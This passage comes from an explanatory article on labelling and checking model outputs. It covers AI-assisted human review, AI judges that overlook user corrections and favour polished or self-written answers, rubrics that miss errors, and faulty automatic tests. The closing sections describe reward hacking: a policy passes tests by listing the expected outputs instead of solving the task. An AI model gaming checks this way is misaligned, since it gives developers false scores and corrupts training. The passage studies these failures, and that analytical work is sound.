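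Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped even more when the verdict was right, raising accuracy to 86%. But when it was wrong, reviewers did significantly worse than those with no help. A verdict with only a confidence score had the same harmful effect, even though the score was low for all of these sentences and the assistant warned reviewers that its verdict could be wrong. Because the model was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, the harm cancelled much of the benefit.

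The researchers tested debate by showing reviewers two complete arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. Reviewers did not rely too heavily on the incorrect argument, but the correct one didn't help them, and their accuracy was about the same as without assistance and significantly lower than with evidence alone. The researchers suspect that some reviewers ignored the debate because it was twice as long as any other form of assistance.

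This was a weak version of debate, with a single round and a model not trained to argue both sides. In earlier studies that Jain and colleagues cite, debate helped only when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a story the judge had not read. In this study, reviewers could search the web themselves.

Reviewers also improved with practice. In a later round, reviewers from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. Showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. Dividing the work between the model and the reviewers by confidence was still more accurate than either alone, at 90.3%.

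Practice may also explain part of the earlier gain from evidence. The 91.3% result came from an experiment open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have raised the later figure. A comparison between groups that worked at the same time is fairer, and it shows a smaller gain from evidence.

### What can replace the reviewer

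Developers often need more labels than people can supply. They can use a language model as a judge, with or without a written rubric, or use a verifiable reward.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | The prompt, one or more answers and general instructions | A score or preference, often with a reason | Those the judging model can recognise | Those that the judging model would also make |
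| Written rubric | The same, with a list of specific criteria | Marks for each criterion and a total | Those that a criterion covers | Those that its author did not foresee |
| Verifiable reward | The answer, with a known solution or a set of tests | Usually 1 or 0 | Those that change a checked result | Bad reasoning and untested cases |

An AI judge can know more facts than most reviewers and does not get tired. But some judges are easy to mislead, as Wu found by telling them that they had chosen the other answer. They also tend to favour their own output. One response is to have a different model criticise the output, which *ACT as Human* (2025) reports worked better in its data-labelling system than having a model criticise its own. A different model can still miss errors, though, because models from separate families made identical mistakes in the medical genetics tests.

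### Corrections that AI judges overlooked

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether a model can judge a correction it could not have made. The study used answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash put a single error into each answer in four ways: reversing cause and effect, leaving out an essential detail, swapping a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. One omission turned a command that deleted inactive users' accounts into one that deleted everyone's.

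Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the kind of short message a user might send to correct the error. Two models then revised each faulty answer, once with this feedback and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had access to the intended correction and judged whether each revision had made it. The researchers repeated the process with feedback from 1,000 real conversations.

Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so Gemini should always have preferred the one with feedback.

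| Revising model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, 42.7% and 77.9%, than its detailed results.)

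Across all the planted errors, the judge rated Gemini 3 Flash's revisions without feedback as better in 37.8% of comparisons, those with feedback as better in 27.2%, and the rest as ties. A developer who trusted this judge would have concluded that user feedback made the answers worse.

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better with Qwen3-8B's revisions than with Gemini 3 Flash's because it could easily detect many errors that the small Qwen model could not correct. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, its accuracy was only 67.6%. Gemini 3 Flash is closer in ability to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the judge often missed the errors that Flash could not correct.

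To test this explanation, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions, again using only pairs where one answer had fixed the error and the other had not. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of the pairs whose errors it could fix without feedback, but in only 72.2% of those where it had needed feedback. Revising an answer and comparing two answers both require the model to find the error, so a gap in its knowledge can affect both. Some errors may also be harder for any judge to find, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

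The judge also seems to have made mistakes because of style, preferring a polished answer that was still wrong to a plainer one that was right. When it compared the original answers with the faulty copies, which differed only in the planted error, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. The revisions, by contrast, also differed in wording, tone and layout, and in a separate classification, models without feedback made more changes of this kind. The comparisons with faulty copies are not a direct test of style, because they included easy errors as well as hard ones.

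The findings for real conversations are less certain. Automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed well with human checks for planted errors (kappa 0.81), but much less for real feedback (kappa 0.24). The researchers also used a model to discard complaints that were matters of taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, which left just under half of the feedback.

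Feedback helped even when it did not contain the answer. In a smaller test on planted errors, telling Qwen3-8B only that its answer was wrong raised the share of errors it fixed by about 10 percentage points. Describing the problem raised it by 17 points, and explaining how to fix it raised it by 32. These models were revising answers, not training on labels, so this is only indirect evidence of what a "bad" label teaches. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the judge's bias to carry over to training. If it does, AI-labelled pairs will be least accurate on the errors the policy most needs help with, at least when the judge and the policy have similar abilities.

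### Rubrics and the errors they name

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better at checking for a particular correction than at choosing the better of two answers. Similarly, human reviewers in the CriticGPT study agreed with each other more about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than about which critique was better overall.

A rubric uses this advantage by replacing a general question with specific ones. For the leap-year question, a developer might award three points for saying that century years divisible by 400 are leap years, one for a correct example and one for a friendly tone. Answer A gets three points because it gives the right rule and nothing else. Answer B gets the rule wrong but earns two points for a correct example and a friendly tone.

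If the developer forgets about the year 2000 and gives the three points for saying that century years are an exception, Answer A still gets three points, but B gets all five. Every reviewer or AI judge who applies this rubric correctly will reward the wrong answer.

A model can write rubrics for thousands of prompts, but they may leave out facts the model lacks. If the same model is also trained as the policy, the rubrics will tend to miss the policy's own mistakes. An expert can add a missing criterion, which may be a better use of their time than labelling pairs of answers, since one correction applies to every answer to that prompt.

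The weight given to each scoring criterion also affects what the policy learns. If a friendly tone and an example are easier to produce than a correct rule, the policy will learn them first, and enough easy points can outweigh a serious error. A developer can prevent this by awarding points only to accurate answers, as long as the judge can tell whether an answer is accurate.

### When automatic checks are wrong

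A verifiable reward avoids many of these problems because a program computes it. A confident tone does not affect the result, and the same answer gets the same result every time. Zhu and colleagues used such checks to train models on wrong answers alone. But a program checks only what its programmer wrote into it, and a programmer's mistake can make it accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

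Suppose a task asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the tests use 2023, 2024 and 1900. A function that counts a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100 passes all three tests, even though it gets 2000 wrong. Accepting this function is a false positive. If the tests require the output "Yes" but the task description doesn't specify it, a correct function that returns "True" will be rejected, which is a false alarm.

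These faults affect training differently. Because no test covers 2000, a wrong rule earns reward whenever the policy uses it. The unstated requirement may have no effect at first, because GRPO learns from differences in scores, and there are none if every answer fails. But if one wrong function happens to return "Yes" and pass, training will favour it over all the correct ones.

Faulty tests also make scores hard to interpret. Suppose that 10 out of 100 problems have tests that reject every solution that follows the instructions. A model that solves every problem as written would score 90%. A model that scored 95% would not be more capable, and might have seen the tests during training or learned to guess their hidden requirements.

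Checks used in practice have faults, such as the wrong answer keys in the benchmarks that researchers cleaned up in 2025. Trębacz and colleagues report that their code checker, when used inside OpenAI, exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets the company had trusted.

A policy can also exploit a check on purpose-built tasks by producing the expected outputs without solving the problem, for instance with a function that only lists the tested years. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, passes 20 by exploiting the tests and fails 30. Its score is 70% if the exploits count as successes, 50% if they count as failures and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those 20 tasks out. A score therefore means little unless the evaluator explains how exploits were counted. Training offers no such choice once the reward has been given, because an exploit that the check accepts receives the same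 reward as a real solution.

Developers can look for these faults by asking an expert to read some of the outputs that passed and some that failed. The expert can find wrong outputs that passed because a test was missing, as well as correct outputs that a test rejected. A small sample will reveal only common faults. If an expert checks 50 passing programs and all of them are correct, up to 6% of passing programs could still be wrong, by the rule of three.
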